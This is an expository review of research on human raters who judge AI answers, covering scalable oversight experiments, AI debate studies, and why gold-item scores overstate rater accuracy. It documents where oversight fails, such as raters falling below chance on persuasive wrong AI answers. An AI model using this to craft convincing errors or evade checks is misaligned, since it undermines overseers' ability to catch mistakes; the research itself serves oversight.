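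Changes in overall confidence seem to carry over between tasks. In one experiment in *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, participants trained on a letter task or a dot-colour task, and the researchers altered the feedback to shift their confidence. The shift also appeared when participants switched to the other task, and their accuracy did not change. Similarly, raters whose training made them less confident about medical answers might also be less confident about legal ones, even if it taught them nothing useful about law.

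Few studies have directly tested whether better judgment carries over. *Repeated Feedback Can Benefit Seven-Year-old's Uncertainty Monitoring in a Memory Task* reviewed the literature and found only one earlier study, with adolescents, that tested whether feedback on confidence helped with a separate task.

### Do the same people judge well in every subject?

If the ability to sense one's own errors were entirely specific to each subject, training it in one subject would be unlikely to help in another. Researchers can test for a more general ability by checking whether people who are good at sensing their errors in one task are also good at it in others.

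In their first experiment, Bornstein and Zickafoose gave 117 students questions about general knowledge and about two people who had addressed their class. Students who were more overconfident on one set also tended to be more overconfident on the other, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation for resolution, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was only 0.16. A person's overall level of confidence seems more consistent across subjects than their resolution.

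Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 young adults four tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general-knowledge questions, comparing numbers of dots, and manipulating short strings of letters and numbers. The correlations in metacognitive efficiency between tasks ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, and five of the six were clearly above zero. The highest was between general knowledge and dot comparison, even though people's performance on those two tasks was unrelated.

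These figures come from a statistical model that allows for the noise in individual scores, which was considerable because each person made only 40 decisions per task. With a simpler analysis of individual scores, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, and only two of the six remained statistically significant. The researchers' simulations suggest that, with so few decisions, the model recovers the true correlations better than the simpler analysis does. However, they had not planned to use the model when they registered the study, and its estimates are imprecise. Plausible values for the highest correlation range from 0.36 to 0.94.

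Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that people may share a general ability to judge how hard a question is. This ability could help a rater recognise the kind of question people often get wrong, even when the rater doesn't know the answer. But the questions an AI gets wrong are not always the ones people find hard, and they differ from one model to the next.

A shared ability would not mean that practice in one subject improves judgment in another. Tall people tend to do well at both basketball and volleyball, but playing basketball doesn't make them taller. Correlations between subjects are more directly useful for selecting raters than for predicting whether training carries over. If scores in two subjects follow the usual bell-curve pattern with a correlation of 0.28, 59% of people in the top half in one subject will also be in the top half in the other, compared with 50% if the scores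 were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.69, the figure is 74%.

A project has to select people by their actual test scores, which include the noise. With the correlations from the simpler analysis, only 52% to 58% of people who score in the top half on a 40-question test in one subject would also do so in another. A longer test would make selection more reliable by reducing the noise, but it would still measure how well people judge their own answers rather than an AI's. A project would do better to have candidates judge AI answers in at least two subjects and check whether the same people do well in each.

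## Does the skill survive when the questions get harder?

Raters can face harder questions than the ones they trained on, even within the same subject. Someone who practised on introductory medical questions may later have to judge an AI's advice on a rare drug interaction. Such an increase in difficulty is likely because questions with trusted answers tend to be easier than those where developers most need human judgment. If the new questions are hard enough, even a rater who remembers everything they were taught may do little better than before the training.

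### A simple model of difficulty

Suppose a rater sees one right and one wrong answer and has to pick the right one. The rater either works out which is right or guesses. A simple model of the chance of success is

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5/(1 + e^(b − a)),

where a is the rater's ability and b is the difficulty of the item. The fraction 1/(1 + e^(b − a)) is the chance that the rater can tell the two answers apart. When ability equals difficulty, that chance is 50%, and guessing on the other half brings accuracy to 75%. The table shows what happens when training raises a from 0 to 1.

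| Difficulty (b) | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 94.0% | 97.6% | 3.6 |
| 0 | 75.0% | 86.6% | 11.6 |
| 2 | 56.0% | 63.4% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 1.5 |

The transfer ratio from items of difficulty b = 0 to items of difficulty b = 4 is only about 0.13, even though the rater's ability has risen by the same amount on both. A low ratio after a difficulty shift is therefore weak evidence that raters learned a skill that works only on easy items. The smaller gain is also harder to detect. With independent judgments and the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 180 judgments per group at b = 0 and about 18,000 at b = 4.

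In this model, accuracy never falls below 50%. Real raters can do worse if they choose the answer that sounds more convincing and it is wrong. Suppose the wrong answer sounds more convincing in 70% of hard pairs. A rater who can't tell which answer is right will then be right 30% of the time, and the formula becomes 0.3 + 0.7/(1 + e^(b − a)). At b = 4, training raises accuracy from 31% to 33%, which is still worse than choosing at random.

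Majority voting would not correct this shared mistake, and raters' confidence would not necessarily reveal it. *From a Measure of Confidence* notes that people tend to be highly confident in widely shared answers, even wrong ones.

### Checking habits and subject knowledge

The single number a combines checking habits, such as redoing the arithmetic, with knowledge of the subject. A rater needs both to catch most errors, so how much a better habit helps depends on how much of the answer the rater can understand.

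Suppose an AI's legal argument has ten steps, one of which is wrong. A rater who examines half of the steps and understands 80% of those will catch the error 40% of the time. If training leads the rater to examine 90% of the steps, the figure rises to 72%. On a harder argument, where the rater understands only 10% of the steps they examine, the same increase in steps examined raises detection only from 5% to 9%, because the rater can't tell whether most of the steps are sound.

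A rater who doesn't understand a statute can still notice that the AI misquoted it. But an argument can be wrong without any misquotation or contradiction.

The high detection rates in some studies of AI reasoning come from material that people could follow, such as the school arithmetic in Lim and colleagues' experiment. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), which tested ways of presenting AI reasoning, limits its main conclusions to users who understand the content.

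Software can extend what a rater can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that this does not remove the limit, because the rater still has to use the tool correctly and interpret its output. The paper also doubts that formal proofs would remove it, because people would have to trust the AI that wrote a long one. That seems too pessimistic, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step without trusting the author. The rater then only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. But few questions in law or medicine can be stated formally.

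### Confidence on hard questions

A rater who recognises that a question is too hard can pass it to a specialist. But people tend to be more overconfident on harder sets of questions and are often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. On two-choice general-knowledge questions, overconfidence usually begins when people get fewer than about 75% of the answers right.

Some of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, identified three causes that involve no bias in how people think:

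- Confidence in a two-choice answer runs from 50% to 100%. Any slip in reporting a confidence of 50% can only be upward, and any slip at 100% can only be downward.
- Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so luck affects both sides of the comparison. Suppose someone has a 75% chance on every question and says so each time. If they happen to score 65% on one test and 85% on another, they will look overconfident on the "hard" test and underconfident on the "easy" one.
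- Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated. Sets with unusually low accuracy will therefore tend to have confidence closer to the average.

Juslin and colleagues corrected data from their own laboratory for the first two causes. Before the correction, a ten-point drop in accuracy was associated with a 6.3-point rise in overconfidence. After the correction, the rise was 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.7, so the remaining effect may be zero.

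Juslin and colleagues also compared 95 sets of results from questions that researchers had selected with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. They attribute the difference to trick questions, on which a normally sensible inference leads to the wrong answer. RLHF might make a model's wrong answers misleading in a similar way.

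Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, took the statistical argument further. If d is accuracy on a test and f is average confidence, then

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d).

A negative result means that overconfidence rises as accuracy falls, which is called the hard-easy effect. The result is always negative when confidence varies less between tests than accuracy does. Merkle showed that this holds for nearly all realistic judges, including perfectly calibrated ones, and concluded that the effect can't be used to infer anything about how people form their confidence.

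Neither argument means we can rely on raters' confidence on hard questions. Longer tests reduce the part of the effect that comes from luck, but people may still fail to notice how hard a question is. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* models an observer who reasons correctly about what they see but doesn't know how difficult each trial is. The observer averages over the possible difficulties, and so is overconfident on hard trials and underconfident on easy ones. A rater who has learned how confident to be on moderately difficult practice questions could likewise be overconfident on harder ones.

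Resolution, meaning how well confidence separates correct from incorrect judgments, may also decline on harder questions. In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, a clinical simulation study of nurses, resolution was lower on harder cases. Raising the confidence threshold below which answers go to a specialist would correct for overconfidence but not for lower resolution.

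### When people and a model work together

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic reported one of the more hopeful results on difficult questions in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. The researchers chose questions on which their model did at least as well as typical people but worse than experts, so they could check the results afterwards. Participants could chat with the model before choosing an answer.

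One group answered MMLU exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which were too long to read in that time.

| Average accuracy | MMLU | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best automatic method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

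The experiment also resembled rater accuracy training, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. The researchers hoped this would help participants learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Yet accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the 100 assisted questions. With four people in each group, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a useful gain could have gone unnoticed. Participants may also have learned most of what they could in the first few questions.

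Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task but excluded one from each group. The two excluded people scored 84% and 89% unaided, far above the others. Excluding them kept the questions hard for the remaining participants but also made it harder to see cases where the model didn't help. The researchers acknowledged that revealing the answers removed a central difficulty of real oversight, since nobody would reveal them in practice. They planned to let later participants practise on a different task from the one they were tested on, which would be much closer to a test of transfer.

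Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected that people made the MMLU gains simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, rather than by skilful questioning. The team reanalysed the conversations and found that those ending in a correct answer were shorter, with an average of 4.5 messages from the participant compared with 5.6 for wrong answers. A second dataset showed the same pattern, but the reading task did not.

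This evidence is only suggestive, because people probably ask more about harder questions. But a rough calculation supports the explanation. MMLU questions have four choices, so someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57.2%. If that person used the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57.2% of those questions, the combined score would be 76%. The actual score was 75.4%. The calculation generously assumes that people recognise what they know and that the model does no worse on the questions they don't know.

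The benefit of this strategy shrinks as the questions get harder. If the person knew only 5% of the answers and the model's accuracy stayed the same, the combined score would be 59%, barely better than the model alone.

### Judging a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Without access to outside sources, they gave a first guess, questioned a language model (the paper names GPT-3.5 in some places and GPT-4 in others), and answered again. Everyone knew that the model was right most of the time, and its original answers were correct on three of each person's four questions.

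The instructions included the questioning methods that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. Half of the participants also read arguments for both possible answers before they began.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. When those answers were wrong, participants were right in 72 of 192 cases, or 37.5%. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, and the simple difficulty model can't represent below-chance accuracy.

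Only 40 of the 72 successes came from good judgment, with participants finding contradictions or piecing together useful information from the model's replies. In another 20, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation although its original answer had been wrong. The other 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, outside help or no useful information at all. So people clearly saw through a wrong answer about a fifth of the time.

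People who had read arguments for both sides were more accurate when the model was wrong, and they moved less towards its answer in general. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy over all questions (73% with them and 69% without). Such arguments may help protect raters against rare errors while improving their average accuracy only a little.

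The second experiment gave people more time and better resources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up.

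The guidance gave no overall benefit. People who had it scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer and could stop their research early. Poor guidance may partly explain the results, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

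Researching online made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A person who confirms two minor claims in an answer may take that as support for its conclusion, even though the error is in a third claim.

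Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, proposed a similar explanation for people's overconfidence in their own answers. They asked participants to list reasons for and against each option before choosing. This reduced overconfidence, but later researchers had trouble reproducing the benefit.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it. The sources a layperson finds on a hard question may favour the wrong answer regardless of what the person already believed. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing some people an AI answer for one option and others an AI answer for the opposite option, then comparing what they conclude from the same sources. Participants' research also helped somewhat, since they moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

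Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, so the comparison is weak. Still, it suggests that some people can research hard questions well and that seeing the AI's answer first may not help them.

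### Following an argument you could not have produced

Judging an answer can be much easier than finding it. Almost anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid, even if few people could have solved it quickly. A good explanation may let a rater understand an answer they would never have reached alone. If so, raters' usefulness would decline more slowly than their ability to answer the questions themselves as the questions get harder.

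Experiments with AI judges show that the answer depends on the task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models found some problems, including Sudoku, easier to check relative to how hard they were to solve, but matrix multiplication has no such advantage. Across tasks, models were less accurate at checking where they were less accurate at solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, in difficult mathematics, models verified a larger share of steps correctly than they had generated correctly. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that approved every step would score the same on both measures.

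Difficulty may also affect AI and human judges differently. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that harder problems mainly made AI judges reject correct answers, often because the judge had reached a wrong answer itself. Recchia and colleagues' human participants, who could seldom work out an answer themselves, more often accepted wrong answers.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best support for human judges, because it shows that its participants could use explanations they could not have written. Thirty-two graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, answered questions from an English test that was too advanced for most of them. Working alone, they scored 34%. When they compared pairs of answers from a small AI model before choosing their own, they scored 59%, and with a larger model's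 answers they scored 67%.

But most of that improvement came from the AI. The small model was right 52% of the time and the larger one 66%, so the human judges added seven points to the small model's accuracy and less than two to the larger one's. On difficult mathematics they added seven and five points. The percentages suggest only 64 judgments per condition, so chance could explain differences of this size. Wen, Lou and colleagues also had people read the AI's critiques of its answers. This helped in most cases, but a further round of critiques did not.

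Debate might help judges more, because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about their topic. Participants in the main condition chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI advocate, which argued for the right answer half the time, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

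The first rise is statistically significant, but it only took people from below chance to slightly above it. The two groups also started from different levels. Their final scores differ by nine points, with a standard error of about eight by a rough calculation from the published percentages, so it is uncertain whether debate works better than a single advocate. More encouragingly, people's more confident judgments were still more likely to be right on these unfamiliar topics. Among people who read debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

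Debate may also be least helpful to the people who most need correcting. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised accuracy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 points among sceptics.

Irving and Askell warned that debate may not help judges below some minimum level of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, cites an experiment in which people with no coding experience judged AI debates about code, with mostly negative results. Carro and colleagues saw a possible example in an AI judge, the small model Gemma-3-4B, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates. If such a threshold exists, a little training could greatly help a rater just below it but barely help one far below it.

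Researchers have varied the gap between judge and debater more systematically with AI judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters made little difference to the judge's accuracy. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder as the judges improved, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. *Scaling Laws* also covered other forms of oversight, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that success rates for all of them fell as the supervised system became stronger.

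No published experiment appears to have trained human raters and then tested them on steadily harder AI answers. A researcher could test this by giving trained and untrained raters the same new questions at several levels of difficulty. The trained group's lead should shrink on the hardest questions even if its members forget nothing, so the researcher would compare the decline with the one the difficulty model predicts. A much faster decline would suggest that the course taught something that works only on easier answers. If the trained group fell below 50% accuracy, the wrong answers would be persuading even trained raters, and more practice on easy items would be unlikely to fix that.

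## Why can scores on gold items overstate accuracy on the cases that matter?

Measuring raters' accuracy requires an answer key, even on harder questions, so most projects judge raters by their scores on gold items. Those scores are a fair guide to a rater's other work only if the other items are similar and the rater treats them the same way, and often neither is true. Most of the evidence comes from radiologists, fingerprint examiners and online workers who label images or products, rather than people who judge AI answers.

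### What a gold score implies on its own

Suppose 30% of a project's items have keys, and a rater judges 90% of those correctly. The manager then knows that 27% of all the rater's verdicts are right and 3% are wrong, but knows nothing about the other 70%. If k is the share of items with keys, g is accuracy on them and u is accuracy on the rest, then

overall accuracy = k × g + (1 − k) × u.

Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. Only an assumption about the items without keys can narrow the range.

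| Assumption about the items without keys | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27% to 97% |
| The rater does no better on them than on gold items | 27% to 90% |
| As above, and no worse than guessing between two answers | 62% to 90% |
| As above, and at most 20 points worse than on gold items | 76% to 90% |
| The rater does equally well on both | 90% |

Raters can do even worse than guessing. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants were right only 37.5% of the time when the AI was wrong. A rater who was equally inaccurate on every item without a key would be right 53% of the time overall.

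A project can sometimes replace an assumption with evidence by having experts work out the answers to randomly chosen items without keys. If a rater had judged 70 out of 100 such items correctly, the rater's overall accuracy would probably lie between 70% and 82%. This works only when experts can find the answers. The items also have to be chosen at random, because experts who picked them would probably pick the clearest ones.

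### Keys exist where experts agree

A common way to make a gold item is to ask several experts and keep the item if they agree. Experts agree more often on easy questions, so this removes many of the hard ones.

Suppose a project has 600 easy answers and 400 hard ones. A rater judges 90% of the easy answers and 60% of the hard ones correctly, or 78% overall. Three experts independently mark every answer right or wrong, and each is correct 98% of the time on easy answers and 75% on hard ones. They will all agree on about 565 easy answers and 175 hard ones. If these become the gold items, the rater will be 83% accurate on them but 64% accurate on the 260 answers that divided the experts. The real gap would probably be wider, because this calculation assumes that the hard answers experts agree on are as difficult for the rater as the other hard answers.

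All three experts will also be wrong together on about six of the hard answers, and a rater who notices an error that fooled them will lose a point. Real experts have similar training and tend to make the same mistakes, so there could be many more such items. These items probably include the most convincing of the confidently stated errors.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose two criteria for gold items in preference data. The items should have answers that are highly certain, and they should look like ordinary items and follow the same distribution. To find certain answers, the researchers use a reward model's estimate P of the probability that people prefer the first of two AI responses. They rank items by

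|P − 1/2|

and take those with the highest values. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of items.

The two criteria conflict. The most certain tenth of items may look like the rest, but it has far fewer close calls. A reward model can also be certain for a bad reason, such as an answer's length, and the gold set would then favour raters who prefer long answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could screen the candidates, which would remove some of these items but not restore the difficult ones. Their method makes sense for detecting raters who are not trying, which is its purpose, but it is less suitable for estimating how accurate raters are on difficult comparisons.

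*Generating Gold Questions for Difficult Visual Recognition Tasks*, by Larlus, Perronnin and colleagues, shows how large the difference can be. Online workers had to identify birds from 200 species. For each photograph, a computer vision program suggested the five most likely species, and the worker chose one of them or "none". The suggested species often looked very similar, and workers chose correctly only 42.5% of the time.

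Ordinary questions would have made poor gold items because an honest worker would have failed most of them, so the researchers built easier ones. The correct answer was one of the ten most popular species, as measured by search engine hits, and the wrong options were species that looked very different. Workers scored 78.3% on these questions, which overstated their accuracy on ordinary questions by almost 36 points.

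Every set of three questions contained one gold question. When workers answered it correctly, they were right on 43.4% of the ordinary questions, compared with 39.4% when they got it wrong. Larlus and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that workers had not spotted the gold questions or rarely tried to cheat. The small difference also means that a worker's answer to a single easy gold question barely predicted their accuracy on the ordinary questions.

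Gold items can also be easier because they take less work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021), online workers had to draw a box around every face in a photograph. The photographs had up to 14 faces, and accuracy fell steadily as the number of faces rose. Scores on gold photographs with only two or three faces would therefore have overstated workers' accuracy on crowded ones. Similarly, checking a two-sentence AI answer takes experts far less work than checking a ten-page one, so gold sets may contain too many short answers.

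### Trying harder on the test

A rater who recognises a gold item has a reason to take more care with it. Suppose a rater is 95% accurate when careful and 75% accurate at a normal pace, and recognises half of the gold items. The rater's gold score will be 85%, ten points higher than their accuracy on ordinary work.

Some gold items are easy to recognise, such as the attention check "Please select the first option" that surveys often include. In an experiment with 90 online annotators, Liu and colleagues compared checks like this with gold items that looked like the ordinary comparisons. For each type, they measured how accurate annotators were on the ordinary comparisons, and compared those who had answered every gold item correctly with those who had missed at least one. The difference was larger for the gold items that looked ordinary, so those items were better at identifying careful annotators.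 But they may also have tested the skill the work required, while the attention checks tested only whether people were reading.

Raters can adjust their effort to a test even if they can't tell which items are gold. Suppose a project pays a bonus to raters who get at least 80 of 100 gold items right. A rater with 95% accuracy is almost certain to earn it. If the rater works faster and accuracy falls to 88%, the chance of earning the bonus is still about 99%. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that if the pass mark stays fixed as the number of gold items grows, the accuracy of a rater who weighs pay against effort will move towards the pass mark.

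This also makes long tests less useful than ordinary statistics would suggest. If raters' effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the number of gold items, n, grew. When raters adjust their effort, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to

1/√(n log n),

even with the best payment rule. Going from 25 gold items to 100 then reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. The gold score can still be accurate in this case, because the rater has relaxed on every item. The mistake would be to assume that a rater who passed easily last month is working just as carefully now.

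Projects can also use "visible gold", which shows workers how they did on a test item soon after they answer it. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried five common ways to improve the face labelling, including paying more for crowded photographs and dividing the work into smaller tasks. Only visible gold helped. Their best version adjusted the testing as people worked and gave warnings and bonuses based on the results. It improved accuracy by 7.5% over the original task. Feedback and rewards could both have contributed, so it isn't clear how much workers learned. A project that uses visible gold needs fresh items for testing.

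### Reuse and leaks

Gold items are expensive, so projects tend to make a few and show them to many people. Raters may remember some of them, or hear about them from colleagues. If a rater with 80% accuracy knows the answers to a fifth of the gold items in advance, their expected score rises to 84%.

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) shows that workers who pool information can often identify the gold items, because a small gold set keeps reappearing. The researchers used records from real jobs to simulate workers who answered only the suspected gold items properly. In some conditions, these simulated workers finished in about a fifth of the original time, and on average their gold scores stayed above the required 70%. A manager could not have judged the rest of their work from those scores.

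Real workers behaved better in a separate experiment, in which 244 people read customer reviews and decided whether each mentioned a problem with a product's size or fit. Some workers saw a marker on every gold item. They spent more time on those items than a control group did, but their accuracy on ordinary items was still higher, at 89.0% compared with 65.9%. Checco and colleagues suggest that workers may have felt less stress when they knew which items counted.

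The experiment can't show how people would behave if they were cheating, because the markers came from the people who had set the task and the workers knew it. But even without markers, the control group scored 81.9% on gold items, 16 points higher than on ordinary ones. The gold items were not obviously easier, since pilot workers had found them slightly harder. An opening quiz had removed workers who did badly on gold items, which may explain part of the gap.

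A larger gold set makes leaks harder to exploit but costs more. In one example from Checco and colleagues, raising the share of gold items from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the project's cost. New items for every rater would be the best protection. A computer can generate these for arithmetic, but an expert still has to write a new question about a drug interaction.

### Luck and pass marks

Selection on a noisy test can inflate scores even if the gold items are a perfect sample of the work and nobody recognises them. Suppose raters need 18 out of 20 to pass. The chance that a rater with true accuracy p passes is

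190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰.

For a rater whose true accuracy is 80%, this comes to about 21%. The table shows what happens with 100 applicants of mixed ability.

| True accuracy | Applicants | Chance of passing | Expected number who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 4% | 0.7 |
| 80% | 60 | 21% | 12.4 |
| 90% | 20 | 68% | 13.5 |

About 27 people pass, and nearly half of them have a true accuracy below the 90% pass mark. Those who pass score 93% on average, but their average true accuracy is 85%. That is still better than the 80% average for all applicants. About a third of the best applicants fail the test.

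Retakes make this worse. With three attempts, each with new questions, half of the raters with 80% accuracy would pass at least once. Low pass marks let in even weaker raters. Checco and colleagues describe a platform that, by default, started with a quiz of ten gold items and required 70% accuracy. If each question had two possible answers, someone who guessed on all ten would have a 17% chance of getting at least seven right.

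With a longer test, far fewer raters pass by luck. If the pass mark is 90 out of 100, fewer than 1% of raters with 80% accuracy will pass. But about two fifths of raters with exactly 90% accuracy will fail, because their true skill is right at the pass mark. To estimate how accurate the selected raters are, a manager can give them a second set of gold items and report only that score. This removes the inflation due to luck, but not the inflation from easy or familiar items.

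### Radiologists in the clinic and on test sets

The accuracy of radiologists who screen for breast cancer, like that of AI raters, is hard to measure. Radiologists see few cancers, so it can take years to measure how many they miss. Screening programmes therefore test them on mammograms (breast X-rays) whose outcomes are known. Researchers have compared their test results with their clinical work, where the outcome often becomes known later.

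Tests can underestimate skill. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen before. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another there. This may be because no patient's health depended on the test.

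Other studies found closer agreement between test and clinical readings. In *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), ten expert readers each reread 200 examinations from their own past work. Agreement between the clinical and test readings was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 when readers could see the patient's earlier images, and 0.69 when they could not. When a separate group read the same test set twice, agreement between the two readings was only 0.77, so test readings matched clinical readings almost as well as they matched other test readings.

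The readers in this study appeared to catch more cancers on the test than in the clinic, though the difference in sensitivity was not significant. The way the researchers chose the images could explain the difference. For each reader, they aimed for ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical detection rate at about half. If a reader normally caught 80% of cancers, chance alone would make the test reading look better than the clinical one.

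The largest gap between test scores and accuracy in normal work appeared when cancers were rare. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which researchers slipped 100 cancer cases into six radiologists' normal work, where about 1% of the women had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cases in normal work, but only 12% in a test set where half of the women had cancer. The clinical setting also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But AI raters could similarly miss a larger share of errors in live work than in a gold set where errors are common.

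A test can get the overall level of accuracy wrong, and it may also rank people poorly. Miglioretti and colleagues compared test and clinical performance for 83 US radiologists, who each read one of four sets of 109 mammograms. Two years later, 48 of them read a fifth set. Across all the sets, the correlation between a radiologist's rank on the test and in the clinic was 0.15 for catching cancers and 0.14 for correctly clearing healthy women. Neither figure was reliably different from zero. With a correlation of 0.15, about 55% of the people in the top half on the test would also be in the top half in practice, compared with 50% by chance.

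Noise explains some of this for cancer detection. The radiologists in the main comparison had seen an average of only 26 cancers each in the clinic, so luck could easily change a radiologist's detection rate there by seven percentage points, and could change it by ten points on a test with 15 cancers. Noise is a weaker explanation for healthy women, because the clinical figures came from an average of more than 3,500 mammograms per radiologist and each test contained about 80 or 90.

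The rankings agreed better on the two test sets that had few cancers and included more subtle ones. The correlation for detection was 0.46 when the researchers counted the cases that a panel of experts would have recalled for further checks, though this estimate is imprecise, with plausible values from 0.16 to 0.69. The correlations were close to zero on the sets with more cancers. It makes sense that subtle cancers help, since obvious ones don't separate good radiologists from average ones. Miglioretti and colleagues were less sure why having fewer cancers would help.

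### Fingerprint examiners

Forensic examiners compare marks from crime scenes with the fingerprints of known people. Their laboratories use proficiency tests that critics have long considered too easy. *Latent Print Proficiency Testing* reports a survey of 198 examiners who had just taken a commercial test. They considered it relatively easy, and the researchers' software analysis found that the prints were of high quality. The results also suggest that examiners may behave differently on tests than in real cases.

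An easy test can show that a fingerprint examiner meets a minimum standard, but a court may take a high score as evidence of skill with smudged or partial prints. Max, Cavise and Gutierrez (2019), three Chicago public defenders who were not examiners, took the tests themselves. In *Three Attorneys Participate in Fingerprint Proficiency Testing*, they questioned what level of competence the tests measure. If people without training can pass a test, passing it is weak evidence of expertise.

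Some laboratories now hide test prints among real cases so that examiners won't change their behaviour for the test, which works as long as they don't recognise the fake cases. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) describes a programme in which examiners first decided whether each print was good enough to search for in a database, then whether any of the results matched. Researchers separately scored the test prints with software that rates image quality from 0 to 100. They called prints above 65 "Good", those from 45 to 65 "Bad" and those below 45 "Ugly".

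Managers of AI raters could copy both ideas by hiding gold items in ordinary work and reporting scores separately for easy, medium and hard answers. They would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the key, such as how often raters disagree about an answer. If 40% of ordinary answers but only 5% of gold items were in the hardest group, the overall gold score would be a poor estimate of accuracy on the job. Managers could then give the hard gold items more weight, as long as there were enough of them. Disagreement can miss hard answers, though, because raters may all accept the same confidently stated error.

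### What gold scores are still good for

Gold scores can be used to catch raters who aren't doing the work. Someone who clicks at random on two-choice items has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right. Easy items work well for this because a careful rater will almost never fail them, which is why Larlus and colleagues built easy bird questions.

Some evidence also suggests that tests can identify weak performers among trained professionals. In England's breast screening programme, researchers compared 452 readers' test results with their performance over three years of clinical work. The 56 readers with unusually low test scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, while the others found 7.9. But the correlation between detection rates on the tests and in practice was only 0.18, so the tests were much less useful for ranking everyone else.

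Gold scores rank raters correctly when the same skills determine performance on gold and ordinary items and raters put equal effort into both. If every rater scores 20 points lower on ordinary items, their order stays the same. The order can reverse if some raters recognise the gold items. A rater who scores 95% on recognised gold items and 70% on ordinary items would rank above one who scores 85% on both.

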